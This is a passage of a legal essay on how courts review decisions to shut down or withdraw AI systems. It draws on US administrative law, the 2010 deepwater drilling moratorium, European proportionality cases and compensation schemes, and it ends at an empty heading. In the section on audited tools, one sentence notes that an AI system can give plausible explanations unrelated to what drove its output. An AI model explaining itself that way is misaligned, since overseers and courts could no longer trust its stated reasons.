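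Gadinis's article does not specify who could sue or what a court should do when a company fails the test. If only shareholders can sue, the people most at risk from a failure to shut down a system would have no way to bring a case, and the shareholders who do sue may be the ones who wanted the model released sooner. Letting an attorney general bring the case, as with OpenAI's nonprofit, would address that problem. If the court awarded damages, they would go to the company and so benefit its shareholders. An order to redo the decision properly might come after the model's release.

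## Second position: defer only if the reasons and the record hold up, as administrative law does

When a government agency orders an AI system shut down, an American court reviewing the order checks whether the agency stated its reasons when it acted and whether those reasons fit the evidence it had. If so, the court accepts the decision, even if the judges would have decided differently. Otherwise, it can cancel the order, however dangerous the system was.

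### The test for arbitrary decisions

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets people harmed by a federal agency's action challenge it in court, unless Congress has ruled this out, as it largely has for export controls. A court can cancel an action it finds "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Judges check whether the agency examined the relevant evidence and explained how that evidence led to its choice, but they may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's.

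Justice White (1983) gave the standard account of this test in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. The federal road safety agency had required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts, and in 1977 it expected 60 per cent of new cars to have airbags. By 1981 carmakers were planning automatic belts for about 99 per cent of cars, and owners could easily detach most of those belts permanently. The agency concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might save few lives, so it dropped the rule. The Supreme Court held that the agency had not justified its decision, partly because it had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags.

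White listed four failings, any of which would normally make a decision arbitrary. The examples on the right apply them to an imaginary department that withdraws an AI model.

| Failing | Example |
|---|---|
| The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider | The department wanted to help a rival developer |
| The agency ignored an important aspect of the problem | The department never considered blocking only the dangerous function |
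| The agency's explanation contradicts its own evidence | The department said the model could write working malware, but its testers had found that it could not |
| The conclusion is too implausible to be a product of expertise or a difference of opinion | The department predicted that a model that only transcribes speech would bring down the power grid |

The Court held that an agency removing a safety rule must meet the same standard as one imposing it, rejecting the carmakers' association's argument for more lenient review of removals. An agency that lifted a stop would therefore have to explain why the danger had passed or why it had changed its mind. Review is much lighter if the agency never ordered a stop.

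### Reasons given at the time

A court judges an agency's order only on the reasons the agency relied on when it made the order. This rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the Commission was considering how to reorganise a utility holding company, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares. The Commission approved a plan that made them give up these shares for what they had paid plus 4 per cent interest, while other preferred shareholders received stock in the new company. The Commission found no dishonesty, but said that earlier court rulings on the duties of trustees required this result.

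The Court found that those rulings did not require this. The Commission then made a better argument, that its long experience of reorganisations had shown how managers could exploit their control over the timing. The Court accepted that the Commission might have been entitled to make that judgment, but the Commission had not made it when it issued the order, so the order could not stand.

Courts are more lenient with other decisions. An appeals court can uphold a ruling for reasons the lower court didn't give, and Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds Congress never stated. But in *Chenery*, Congress had given the decision to the Commission, so if the judges had supplied the missing reason, they would have been making the Commission's choice for it.

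Under the business judgment rule, by contrast, a court can suggest its own business reason for a decision, as the court in the Chicago Cubs case did for the directors. A court applying *Chenery* could not do the same for a department that withdrew a model without explanation, even if the judges could think of an excellent reason.

But an agency that loses in this way can try again. The Commission reconsidered the case and again refused to let the managers' shares take part on equal terms, this time giving its own reasons. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1947).

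### Why later evidence rarely counts

A court also normally looks only at the record, meaning the evidence the agency had. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010), the drilling moratorium case, Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana described the record as the material the agency compiled before the lawsuit. Neither side can add to it afterwards, and explanations that officials or their lawyers think of later do not count.

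This excludes later evidence, whichever side it would help, because the court is reviewing how the department reasoned, and the department could not have relied on facts that nobody had yet found. If a department withdraws a model that then passes every safety test, the developer can't use those results to show that the order was arbitrary. The department can't defend a badly reasoned order with later evidence either, even if researchers discover a month afterward that the model can design a pathogen.

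The court therefore decides something close to whether the stop was warranted, which has little to do with whether it was needed. But it upholds even a warranted stop only if the agency showed that the evidence justified it. An agency with alarming test results in its files can lose because its order didn't mention them.

Later evidence can still affect what happens to the model. The department can issue a new order based on the pathogen discovery, and the court will review that order on a new record. The developer can submit its clean test results, ask the department to lift the stop, and sue if the department refuses without a good reason. A court deciding whether to suspend an order before trial also considers the harm each side and the public would suffer in the meantime, which depends on present facts.

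Courts also make an exception for bad faith. If a challenger makes a strong showing that officials acted improperly, the court can consider evidence from outside the record to find their real motive. The Supreme Court relied on such evidence in *Department of Commerce v New York* (2019), when it concluded that the Secretary of Commerce had given a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. He had said the question would help to enforce voting rights. This exception would matter to a developer that suspected a safety order was a pretext for punishing it.

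### How closely the court looks

In *Baltimore Gas and Electric v Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a rule about nuclear waste. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that waste in permanent storage would release nothing harmful into the environment, although nobody had yet built such a store. The Court said that courts should generally defer most when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. The Commission had also been open about the uncertainty and had made cautious assumptions elsewhere in its calculations.

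A regulator makes the same kind of prediction when it judges whether an untested AI model could help someone attack a hospital network. But in *Baltimore Gas* the Court deferred to a decision that made it easier for nuclear plants to operate. By the same reasoning, courts would also defer to a regulator that examined an AI model, admitted the uncertainty and let it run.

The Supreme Court went further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah, after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court faulted the board for not studying the effects of the extra drilling and refining. The Supreme Court reversed, saying that judges owe agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of such a study. The ruling concerned one environmental statute, but an agency could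 cite it against a developer's complaint that the agency should have run one more test.

Courts do not give agencies such deference on the meaning of a statute. Between 1984 and 2024, they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, but in *Loper Bright v Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means. If a statute lets a department recall "products", for example, a court would decide for itself whether this covers model weights that people have already downloaded. Congress can still give an agency discretion explicitly, for instance by letting it act when "appropriate", and the court then checks only that the agency has stayed within the limits of that discretion.

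Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, reads these rulings as a shared effort to make government easier to understand and hold responsible. On this reading, that is why the Court takes legal interpretation away from agencies but defers to them where deference reduces procedure. If a department stops an AI system and explains its forecast of danger, a court will probably accept the forecast, but it will decide for itself whether the department had the power to act.

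### Acting first and hearing the developer later

Building a record and hearing from the company take time. Courts review most agency stop orders only after they take effect, as Perez notes, but Congress sometimes requires a judge's approval first. For example, a federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, so the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order.

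Due process under the US Constitution usually requires a hearing before the government takes someone's property, but in an emergency the hearing can come later. In *North American Cold Storage v Chicago* (1908), city officials had decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a warehouse were rotten. When the company refused to hand them over, the city blocked deliveries to the warehouse. The Supreme Court held that the city could seize and destroy bad food without a prior hearing, because people might eat the food in the meantime and the owner could sue afterwards.

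At that later trial, the officials would win only if the jury found that the poultry had been unfit to eat. An honest and reasonable mistake would not have been a defence. The Court let officials act at once but subjected them afterwards to a form of outcome review. Rules that protect officials from personal liability have since made such suits much harder to win.

*Mathews v Eldridge* (1976) set the general test for when the government must hold a hearing before it acts. Officials stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his case on paper, and he argued that they should have held a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed, after weighing how much the person stood to lose, how far a fuller procedure would reduce the risk of a mistake, and how much that procedure would burden the government and the public.

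Judges do not put numbers on these considerations, but numbers show how they interact. A hearing should come first if

reduction in the chance of a mistake × loss from a mistake > cost of waiting

Suppose a mistaken withdrawal would cost a developer and its users $50 million before anyone could correct it, and hearing the developer first would cut the chance of a mistake from 30 to 20 per cent. The hearing is then worth $5 million. If it takes a week, and the model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $2 billion disaster during that week, waiting has an expected cost of $20 million, so the department should act first. If the hearing takes only a day, and the risk is spread evenly over the week, waiting has an expected cost of about $3 million, so the hearing should come first.

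An emergency therefore justifies a short hearing more often than it justifies no hearing. Officials can call the developer, describe the test result and ask whether there is an innocent explanation. If even that is too slow, the case for a prompt hearing afterwards is stronger, because nobody outside the government has checked the decision.

### The deepwater drilling moratorium

*Hornbeck* shows how these rules apply to a broad safety shutdown. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers, and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. Ken Salazar, the Secretary of the Interior, had 30 days to report to the president on drilling safety. He released the report on 27 May and suspended deepwater drilling for six months the next day. The order stopped work on 33 wells and froze new permits for drilling in water more than 500 feet deep. Hornbeck, which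 supplied vessels to most of the affected operators, and other companies sued on 7 June.

Judge Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium on 22 June. He accepted that the report contained good safety recommendations, but found no link between its findings and such a broad halt. The report treated water beyond about 1,000 feet as deep and never mentioned 500 feet. It did not analyse the danger from the 33 wells or explain how long the new safety measures would take. Nothing suggested that Salazar had considered suspending individual rigs until they complied with the new rules, the kind of omission over which the agency had lost in *State Farm*.

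The report also misled readers about expert support. Seven experts chosen through the National Academy of Engineering had reviewed a draft that proposed a six-month pause only for exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet. Officials added the blanket moratorium after the experts' final review, but the recommendations were still described in the report's summary as peer-reviewed by all seven. Five of them publicly disagreed with the moratorium.

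Feldman was less convincing on the evidence of danger. Shear rams are blades that cut the drill pipe and seal a well in an emergency. In one study, they failed on three of the six rigs tested. Feldman did not see how this showed that the equipment was unreliable at 500 feet, and asked whether all airplanes were dangerous because one had been. In Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, the environmental lawyer David Guest replied that if a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew the cause. Aviation authorities did much the same with the 737 MAX in 2019, though only after a second crash.

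Guest's comparison is better. Officials who don't yet know why one rig failed can't assume that similar rigs are safe, and three failures in six tests suggested a wider problem. In January 2011 a presidential commission concluded that the causes of the blowout were systemic and could lead to another. But the department had not made this argument in its report, and under the record rule a court could not have used the commission's later findings to uphold the order.

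### The second moratorium

On the day of the ruling, Salazar said a new order would follow. On 12 July he withdrew the first moratorium and issued a second. The government's own inter-agency report, *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), published by the Commerce Department, lists three reasons for the new order: the industry needed time to adopt safety measures, nobody had a good plan for containing a deepwater blowout, and the spill was using all the available clean-up equipment, leaving none for another spill.

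The department pointed to 618 new documents, more than 6,000 pages, as evidence that it had deliberated again. Feldman was sceptical, because nearly every statement in the new order had a basis in material available before the first one. In February 2011 he held the department in contempt, describing its conduct as defiance, according to ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011). He later awarded the companies about $530,000 in legal fees and costs.

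The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed this ruling by two votes to one. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, Judge Southwick (2013) agreed that the department had set out from the start to avoid the effect of the injunction. But Feldman had prohibited only the enforcement of the May order, and only because the department had failed to explain it. The injunction did not prevent the department from issuing a new order, even an identical one with better reasons.

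Judge Jennifer Elrod, who dissented, feared that the ruling would encourage litigants to find clever ways around court orders. Legal Planet's *Fifth Circuit reverses Gulf of Mexico moratorium contempt ruling* (2012), commenting on an earlier version of the decision, accused Feldman and Elrod of judicial activism and a lack of respect for the executive.

Southwick's reading follows from *Chenery*. If an order's only fault is its explanation, the agency must be free to correct the explanation. Otherwise the court would in effect be deciding whether drilling was safe. The companies had also argued that Congress never gave the department power to stop all deepwater drilling, but Feldman did not decide that question. Southwick wrote that an injunction on that ground would have made for "a very different case", since an agency cannot gain a power that a statute withholds by giving better reasons.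 After *Loper Bright*, a developer has more to gain from arguing that an agency lacks statutory power, because the court will interpret the statute itself.

The companies gained very little from their victory. Six days after the injunction, an official told the industry that a second moratorium was coming, and one executive took this as a warning not to spend money on restarting. The department lifted the second moratorium early, on 12 October. Even then companies struggled to get permits, and in *Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar* (2011) Feldman granted an injunction to a company whose applications had stalled.

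### What the moratorium cost

Estimates of the lost jobs vary widely. Economists at Louisiana State University predicted that the state would lose 10,000 to 20,000 jobs, and an industry association said more than 30,000. The inter-agency report estimated that as many as 8,000 to 12,000 jobs might disappear temporarily and that drilling operators would spend $1.8 billion less over six months. Perez cites a 2018 article that put the loss at about 60,000 jobs and the fall in deepwater permits at about 71 per cent.

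Aldy (2014), in *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, compared coastal counties with inland ones before and after the spill and the drilling moratorium. In the five Louisiana parishes that did most to support offshore drilling, employment rose by 1.2 per cent and average wages by about 2 per cent relative to the inland counties. Aldy could measure only the combined effect of the spill, the clean-up and the moratorium, so clean-up jobs may have hidden losses in drilling. Some results do show fewer jobs in firms that served the oil industry.

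Even so, the highest estimates are hard to believe. Only about 9,000 rig workers worked on projects the moratorium covered, and the whole oil and gas industry in the Gulf states, including support services, employed about 110,000 people. The government had an interest in a low figure, but it also had evidence that the early forecasts were wrong. They assumed that drilling companies would dismiss their crews, but most companies had kept them.

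Some of the companies had already lost contracts when Feldman found that the moratorium was causing irreparable harm. He also predicted wider damage, but with no more certainty than the department had in predicting another blowout.

### Proportionality and precaution in Europe

An American court applying the arbitrary-and-capricious test checks that the agency considered whether the safety gained from a shutdown justified its cost, where the statute makes cost relevant. The court does not normally decide that question itself. European courts use proportionality, under which judges also consider whether the measure goes further than its aim requires. They may apply this test leniently or strictly.

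The EU's General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, applied this test leniently in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers were adding virginiamycin, an antibiotic made only by Pfizer, to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. The Council, which represents the EU's member governments, banned this use because resistant bacteria might spread from animals to people. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had reviewed the evidence and found no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer argued that the Council had banned its product without proof of danger.

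The court upheld the ban under the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act before they know for certain whether a risk is real or how serious it is. The court required them to have some scientific basis and to assess the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allowed. An authority may reject its expert committee's conclusion, but it must give reasons of at least comparable scientific quality. The court would find the ban disproportionate only if it was manifestly inappropriate to its aim.

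The Council and the US Interior Department had gone further than their experts advised. The Council won after openly disagreeing with its committee and giving scientific reasons, whereas the Interior Department had implied that its experts agreed. If the European Commission ordered the withdrawal of an AI model under the AI Act, the EU's courts would probably follow the approach in *Pfizer*. The Commission could then act against the advice of the independent experts it had appointed, but only after addressing their findings in detail.

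The UK Supreme Court applied proportionality more strictly in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013). In 2009 the Treasury had ordered Britain's financial firms to stop doing business with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, saying it had provided services to companies involved in Iran's nuclear programme. Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, considered whether the order's aim was important enough, whether the order was rationally connected to that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would have worked, and whether the order fairly balanced the interests of the bank and the public.

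The court cancelled the order by five votes to four. It accepted that ministers deserve wide latitude on national security and that stopping nuclear proliferation was important enough to justify severe measures. But any Iranian bank with international business could have provided the same services, often without knowing what they were for. The Treasury had not justified shutting out one bank while leaving its competitors in the market.

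By six votes to three, the court also held that the Treasury should have given the bank a chance to respond before making the order. The Treasury relied on the bank's right to go to court afterwards, but the majority held that this could not replace a prior hearing when one was practical. Chicago's officials had a stronger reason to act without a prior hearing in 1908, because people might have eaten the poultry before one was held.

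A regulator's order can be faulted for being too broad or too narrow. In *Hornbeck*, Feldman faulted an order for stopping every deepwater rig because one had failed. In *Bank Mellat*, Sumption faulted an order for stopping one bank when the problem was common to many. A regulator that withdraws one company's model should therefore be ready to explain why comparable models can stay on the market. If it withdraws every model above a certain size, it should be able to show why size is a reasonable sign of danger.

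### Deference to audited tools

Regulators may increasingly use AI to decide whether to stop an AI system. They could, for example, use automated agents to test a new model for hacking ability, without being able to trace how the agents reached each conclusion. This would make it hard to review the decision by its reasons. Caputo warns that an AI system can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with what drove its output. A regulator that pasted such an explanation into its order would formally comply with *Chenery* without giving the real basis for its decision.

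Caputo proposes "deference to audit". An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system it relied on, covering the system's purpose, data, test results, known weaknesses, monitoring and changes. If the agency had also stress-tested the system and had independent reviewers verify that it met set standards, a court would presume that the technical part of the decision was reasonable. Challengers could still win by finding a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed, but not by simply arguing that AI is untrustworthy. Courts would be more sceptical of an agency that skipped the audit.

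Courts already lack the knowledge to check an air-pollution model's parameters, but they can more easily check whether somebody competent validated the model. Internal audit units would do some of the validation. Government bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would check them from outside, and a central office would concentrate on the systems with the greatest impact.

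The proposal covers only the AI tools an agency uses, not its reasoning as a whole. An audit might show that a testing agent reliably detects a model's hacking ability, but it could not show that a given level of ability justifies withdrawing the model from millions of users. The agency would still have to defend that judgment about how much risk to accept. Caputo makes a similar point about "value laundering", in which officials hide a political choice behind a technical system.

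Caputo worries that agencies will come to depend on the companies that supply their AI. In a shutdown case, the supplier could be the developer under investigation or one of its competitors, and an auditor would need to check for this conflict of interest as carefully as for technical errors.

Caputo concedes that audits might only add another layer of paperwork. The proposal depends on audits becoming cheaper through reuse, so that one evaluation of a testing system can support many decisions. Caputo accepts that the proposal fails if auditing costs grow as fast as the systems' complexity.

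### Why coercive power owes reasons

The case for this position over the business judgment rule is that the state can penalize people who disobey its order to shut down an AI system. Unlike a company's shareholders, those people did not choose to accept the decision-maker's authority. They can reasonably demand reasons for the order and an independent check that those reasons are more than a formality.

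Reasons also help the people an order binds. A developer that knows which test its model failed can dispute the result or fix the fault. In the second drilling order, the department explained which problems had to be solved and provided for an early end if they were, and it did lift the order early.

The duty to produce a record also helps a developer that suspects favouritism or revenge, because the agency must show the court the material it considered and connect it to the decision. The problem with the experts in *Hornbeck* mattered because the judge could compare the report with what they had actually reviewed. A court applying the business judgment rule would have started by presuming that Salazar was properly informed.

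Defenders of the business judgment rule can object that some reasons are too dangerous to publish. If an order described exactly how someone had bypassed a model's safeguards, others would learn how to do it. But a court can read sensitive material in private, and Caputo suggests letting challengers' experts see it too, under a confidentiality order. Governments also tend to overstate the need for secrecy. In *Bank Mellat*, the UK Supreme Court held its first ever closed hearing, at the Treasury's request, and concluded afterwards that the secret material had made no difference to the case.

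They can also object that explanations take time and staff. Caputo cites a recent American air-quality standard, where changing a single number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. A regulator facing a dangerous model could not work that slowly, but it would not have to, because *State Farm* allows a court to uphold an imperfectly explained decision if the court can reasonably follow the agency's reasoning. For an urgent order, two pages identifying the test, the danger and why a lesser measure would not work might be enough, provided they are true.

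The argument is weaker when the decision to stop is made inside a company. When OpenAI's safety committee delays a release, it restrains the company that gave it that power, and nobody outside the company loses anything they were entitled to. It may still be wise for the committee to record its reasons, but it does not owe them to the company in the way that a government department owes reasons to the people its decisions affect.

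## Third position: judge by results, and pay for stops that proved unneeded

A careful board, or a department with a complete file, can still stop a system that was safe. A court applying the business judgment rule or the arbitrary-and-capricious test could uphold that decision without asking what it achieved. Under outcome review, the reviewer first looks at the harm the stop prevented and the losses it caused, then either holds the decision-maker responsible for the result or makes the state pay for it.

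### Why results should count

People who object to a particular shutdown often argue from its results. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, asked of the US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, "what did Friday actually buy us?" Mozilla's engineers had used an earlier Anthropic model to find 271 bugs that they fixed in one release of the Firefox browser. Krikorian argued that other developers were beginning to offer similar hacking ability, so the order took a tool away from defenders without removing the danger, though it might have gained some time. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, complained that officials could use the same power again "with no requirement to demonstrate actual harm".

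Judging by results is attractive partly because results are hard to fake. An oversight body knows what a reviewer of its procedure will look for, so it can decide first, then commission a report, record a discussion of alternatives and write an order that avoids every failing listed in *State Farm*. Judge Feldman suspected the Interior Department of something similar when it issued its second drilling moratorium. But if a regulator withdraws a model because it can supposedly write working malware, and independent testers find that it can't, the regulator's paperwork won't change that finding.

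The public also cares little about procedure for its own sake. People want the electricity to stay on and their savings to stay in their accounts. A long explanation does not help patients whose hospital loses a useful model for no good reason.

A body that never checks its results can't tell whether it stops too many systems or too few. Governments already accept this argument for ordinary regulation. In 2011, President Barack Obama's Executive Order 13563 required US agencies to plan periodic reviews of their significant existing rules, so they could change or repeal the ones that worked badly. An agency could review its shutdown orders in the same way.

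The difficulty is that a stop can be warranted without being needed, so one false alarm is poor evidence against the body that ordered it. A reviewer can partly avoid this problem by scoring the forecast behind the order. Suppose two regulators each withdraw ten models, and later tests show that one model in each group was dangerous. One regulator had put the chance of danger at 10 per cent for every model, and the other at 90 per cent. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better:

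Regulator who said 10 per cent: (0.9² + 9 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.09

Regulator who said 90 per cent: (0.1² + 9 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.73

Both regulators ordered the same number of stops with the same results, but one of them badly misjudged the danger. A regulator that had to publish such scores would have a reason to improve, and its score would not suffer merely because nine of its ten stops proved unneeded. The method works only for questions that someone can later answer, such as whether a model has a particular ability.

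### Blame or compensation

A reviewer who finds that a stop was unneeded could penalise the officials who ordered it. They might lose their jobs, their powers or part of their budget. They might also have to pay damages themselves, as Chicago's food inspectors might have in 1908 if a jury had found the poultry fit to eat. The reviewer could instead leave the officials alone and compensate anyone the stop harmed.

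In the earlier example, a regulator withdraws a model over a 10 per cent risk that three weeks of testing then rule out. Suppose the developer loses $30 million. A law that blames the regulator would penalise them for a decision that was probably right. If the law instead compensates the developer, the government pays the $30 million and the regulator can make the same decision next time without a mark on their record. Compensation therefore avoids the most obvious injustice of judging by results, because the payment is not a judgement of how well anyone decided.

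One advantage of blame is that it can apply to either kind of mistake. A minister can dismiss an official who let a dangerous system run as easily as one who stopped a safe system. A scheme that only compensates developers for unneeded stops attaches a financial cost to stopping a safe system but none to letting a dangerous one run, unless people hurt by a missed stop can also claim compensation.

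### Suing the American government over a mistake

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States when a federal employee's negligence injures them. But it excludes claims based on a "discretionary function", even if the employee abused that discretion. A court first considers whether the employee had a choice, and then whether it was the kind of choice that involves public policy. If both are true, the court has no power to hear the case.

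The U.S. Supreme Court's *Berkovitz by Berkovitz* (1988) concerned an alleged failure to stop the release of a vaccine. In 1979 Kevan Berkovitz, then two months old, caught polio after taking an oral polio vaccine. The family alleged that federal officials had approved the release of a batch that did not meet the required standards. The Court let the suit go ahead because, on those facts, the officials had no discretion to release the batch.

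Officials who do have a choice get broad protection. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), a shareholder of an insolvent savings and loan association accused federal regulators of supervising its directors negligently and meddling in its daily business. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the exception can cover day-to-day management decisions as well as high-level planning.

A developer whose model was withdrawn by mistake would therefore not win a claim by showing that the department misread the test results. It would have a better chance if a statute required two independent tests before any withdrawal and the department had run only one. Similarly, the prospects of people injured by a model that the department failed to stop would depend on whether the law said that the department "must" withdraw such a model or only that it "may".

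The Third Circuit's *Fisher Bros. Sales, Inc. v. United States of America* (1995) shows how far this immunity extends. In March 1989 an anonymous caller told the US embassy in Chile that someone would inject cyanide into fruit bound for the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found nothing and called the threat a hoax. After someone called again and claimed that some fruit had already been injected, inspectors in Philadelphia found two grapes with apparent punctures, and three tests indicated cyanide. A second laboratory could not confirm the result, and tests on other grapes from the crate found nothing. Early the next morning the FDA's commissioner barred all Chilean fruit from entering the country and ordered stores to destroy what was already on sale. The ban cost the Chilean fruit industry about $200 million, according to EBSCO's *United States Bans Chilean Fruit After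 Cyanide Scare*.

About 2,400 Chilean growers and exporters sued. They blamed the technicians, who had used up both grapes and left nothing to retest, contrary to the FDA's manual. The court assumed this was true but still dismissed the case, seven votes to six. It held that the growers' losses came from the commissioner's decision, including the decision not to wait for more tests, and that judges could not assess the technicians' part in it without examining the commissioner's reasoning. It also feared that the number of possible claimants would make the government's liability "virtually unlimited".

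*Case of Sour Grapes Shows Suing the FDA Doesn't Pay* summarises the government's defence as "Even if we were stupid, you can't sue us." Judge Roth, writing for the six Third Circuit dissenters, would not have extended the immunity to negligent laboratory work when the commissioner was relying on competent testing to decide what to do. The dissenters' view is better where a measurement largely settles the decision. Keeping part of a sample for retesting doesn't involve a policy choice about how much risk to accept.

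The Fourth Circuit's *Seaside Farm, Inc. v. United States* (2016) followed the same approach. In June 2008 the FDA warned Americans not to eat certain raw tomatoes, which investigators had linked statistically to a salmonella outbreak. A month later, investigators traced the outbreak to jalapeño and serrano peppers from Mexico. Seaside, a South Carolina tomato farm, claimed $15 million. It pointed out that the FDA had tested no tomatoes before the warning and that no tomato in the country ever tested positive. Judge Wilkinson refused to put the FDA "between a rock and a hard place", where growers would sue if it warned too early and sick consumers would sue if it warned too late.

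The court in *Seaside* also said that it would not examine whether the officials had weighed policy considerations, because it was enough that such a decision normally involves them. Under the opposite rule in *Chenery*, a court judges an agency's order by the reasons the agency gave. A developer could therefore persuade one court to cancel a shutdown order because the department had no proper reasons, and then lose a claim for damages because another court presumed that the department did have proper reasons.

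### Property rights and emergency measures

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A claim under this clause suits the outcome view because the owner doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The claim can also succeed when a regulation seizes nothing but goes so far that it amounts to a taking.

Other tomato growers tried this route after the 2008 warning. Food Safety News' *Federal Claims Court* put their claims at about $40 million. They lost in the Federal Circuit in *Dimare Fresh, Inc. v. United States* (2015). Tobin's *Seeing Red* (2016) explains that the court found the FDA had only provided information and had not prohibited anyone from selling tomatoes. The judges had some sympathy for the growers, but told them to ask Congress for a remedy.

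An order to withdraw an AI model does prohibit something, so its developer would get past that obstacle but then face others. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *A Takings Clause Rotten Egg* recounts how a trial court awarded the egg producer Rose Acre Farms $5.4 million over restrictions imposed to control salmonella. The centre, a legal advocacy group, argued that public safety would suffer if the government had to face such claims after every emergency measure. The appeals court reversed the award, and the centre welcomed the ruling.

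Temporary measures are particularly hard to challenge. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Courts instead weigh the economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the measure. An AI developer that loses a few weeks' sales but keeps the model has a weak claim on all three, especially if it knew at launch that the government might intervene.

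### Schneider Electric's €50,000

European law looks more generous to claimants. The European Union's institutions can owe damages for unlawful decisions, including regulatory ones. The claimant must show that the institution broke a rule meant to protect individuals, that the breach was "sufficiently serious", and that it directly caused the loss. Mondaq's *Blocking Mergers Unlawfully* explains that, for decisions involving judgment, a breach is serious enough if the institution "manifestly and gravely disregards the limits of its discretion". A procedural breach can also qualify.

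Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment, acquired 98.7 per cent of its competitor Legrand through a public share offer in August 2001. Two months later the European Commission prohibited the merger, and in January 2002 it ordered Schneider to sell. According to Bruxelles2's *The Schneider ruling, to the great displeasure of European money-makers* (2007), Schneider paid €5.4 billion for Legrand and sold it for €3.6 billion.

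The Court of First Instance annulled the prohibition in October 2002. The Commission had relied on an objection that it never put to Schneider, so the company had no chance to offer asset sales that might have resolved it. WilmerHale's *Europe's Court of First Instance Rules That Schneider Should Be Partially Compensated* notes that the court later treated this without hesitation as a sufficiently serious breach. Schneider claimed about €1.7 billion.

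Schneider still failed to recover most of the money, because it had to prove that the Commission would have approved the merger if it had heard Schneider properly, and nobody could show that. Competition Policy International explains that the full loss on the resale was therefore too remote. In 2007 the court did award Schneider the cost of taking part in the reopened investigation and two thirds of a discount it had given the buyers in return for a later completion date. The court withheld the other third because Schneider had taken the risk of buying Legrand before the Commission had ruled.

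On appeal, the European Court of Justice also refused damages for the discount. It held in *Commission v Schneider Electric* (2009) that Schneider had caused this loss itself by letting the sale go through after the prohibition was annulled, although cancelling would have cost it €180 million. In 2010 the court set the damages for the remaining item at €50,000, about one euro for every 34,000 claimed.

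A developer whose model the Commission unlawfully recalled under the AI Act would probably have the same difficulty. If the Commission could have reached the same decision by a lawful procedure, the developer would recover little more than the cost of going through the procedure again. The developer would be unwise to sell or abandon the model while its case was pending. A recall that was lawful but unneeded would give the developer no claim under this test, since liability depends on a breach and not on the result.

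### When governments have paid

Politicians have sometimes paid compensation that a court would not have ordered. In November 1959, just before Thanksgiving, the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare announced that a weedkiller misused on some cranberry bogs might cause cancer. By the middle of the month, fresh cranberry sales were down 63 per cent from a year earlier and canned sales were down 73 per cent, Becky Little writes for History. Tests eventually cleared 99 per cent of the crop, but the growers lost more than $40 million worth of fruit, according to *Cranberry scare of 1959*.

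The government promised $10 million for unsold, uncontaminated berries, according to TIME's *Cranberries Redeemed*. Little puts the amount it spent at over $8 million, roughly a fifth of the loss. Nobody had to prove that the department had acted carelessly. But the growers also had powerful political support. Richard Nixon and John F. Kennedy, both thinking of running for president, had eaten or drunk cranberries in public during the scare. The Chilean fruit growers of 1989 couldn't vote in US elections, and the FDA rejected all of their claims. If compensation depends on a special decision by politicians, an unpopular AI developer can't count on it.

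Some British statutes have made payment automatic. Under the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*, as it stood in 2017, an authority with reasonable grounds to suspect that goods broke a safety rule could suspend their sale for up to six months. If the goods had not broken any safety rule, the authority had to compensate anyone with an interest in them for losses caused by the suspension, even if its suspicion had been reasonable and the suspension lawful. The only exception was for a person whose own neglect or default had led to the suspension.

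The *Food Safety Act 1990*, as it stood in 2008, allowed an officer who found an imminent risk to health to close a food business at once by issuing a notice. The authority then had to compensate the owner unless it applied to a court within three days and the court agreed that the risk had existed when the officer issued the notice.

Under the two Acts, an arbitrator or court had to establish only whether the goods broke a rule or the kitchen was dangerous, not whether customers would have been hurt. A compensation scheme for AI could similarly pay the developer if later examination showed that the model lacked the ability that led the regulator to withdraw it. That is much easier to establish than whether someone would have used the ability to cause a disaster.

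### What compensation would achieve

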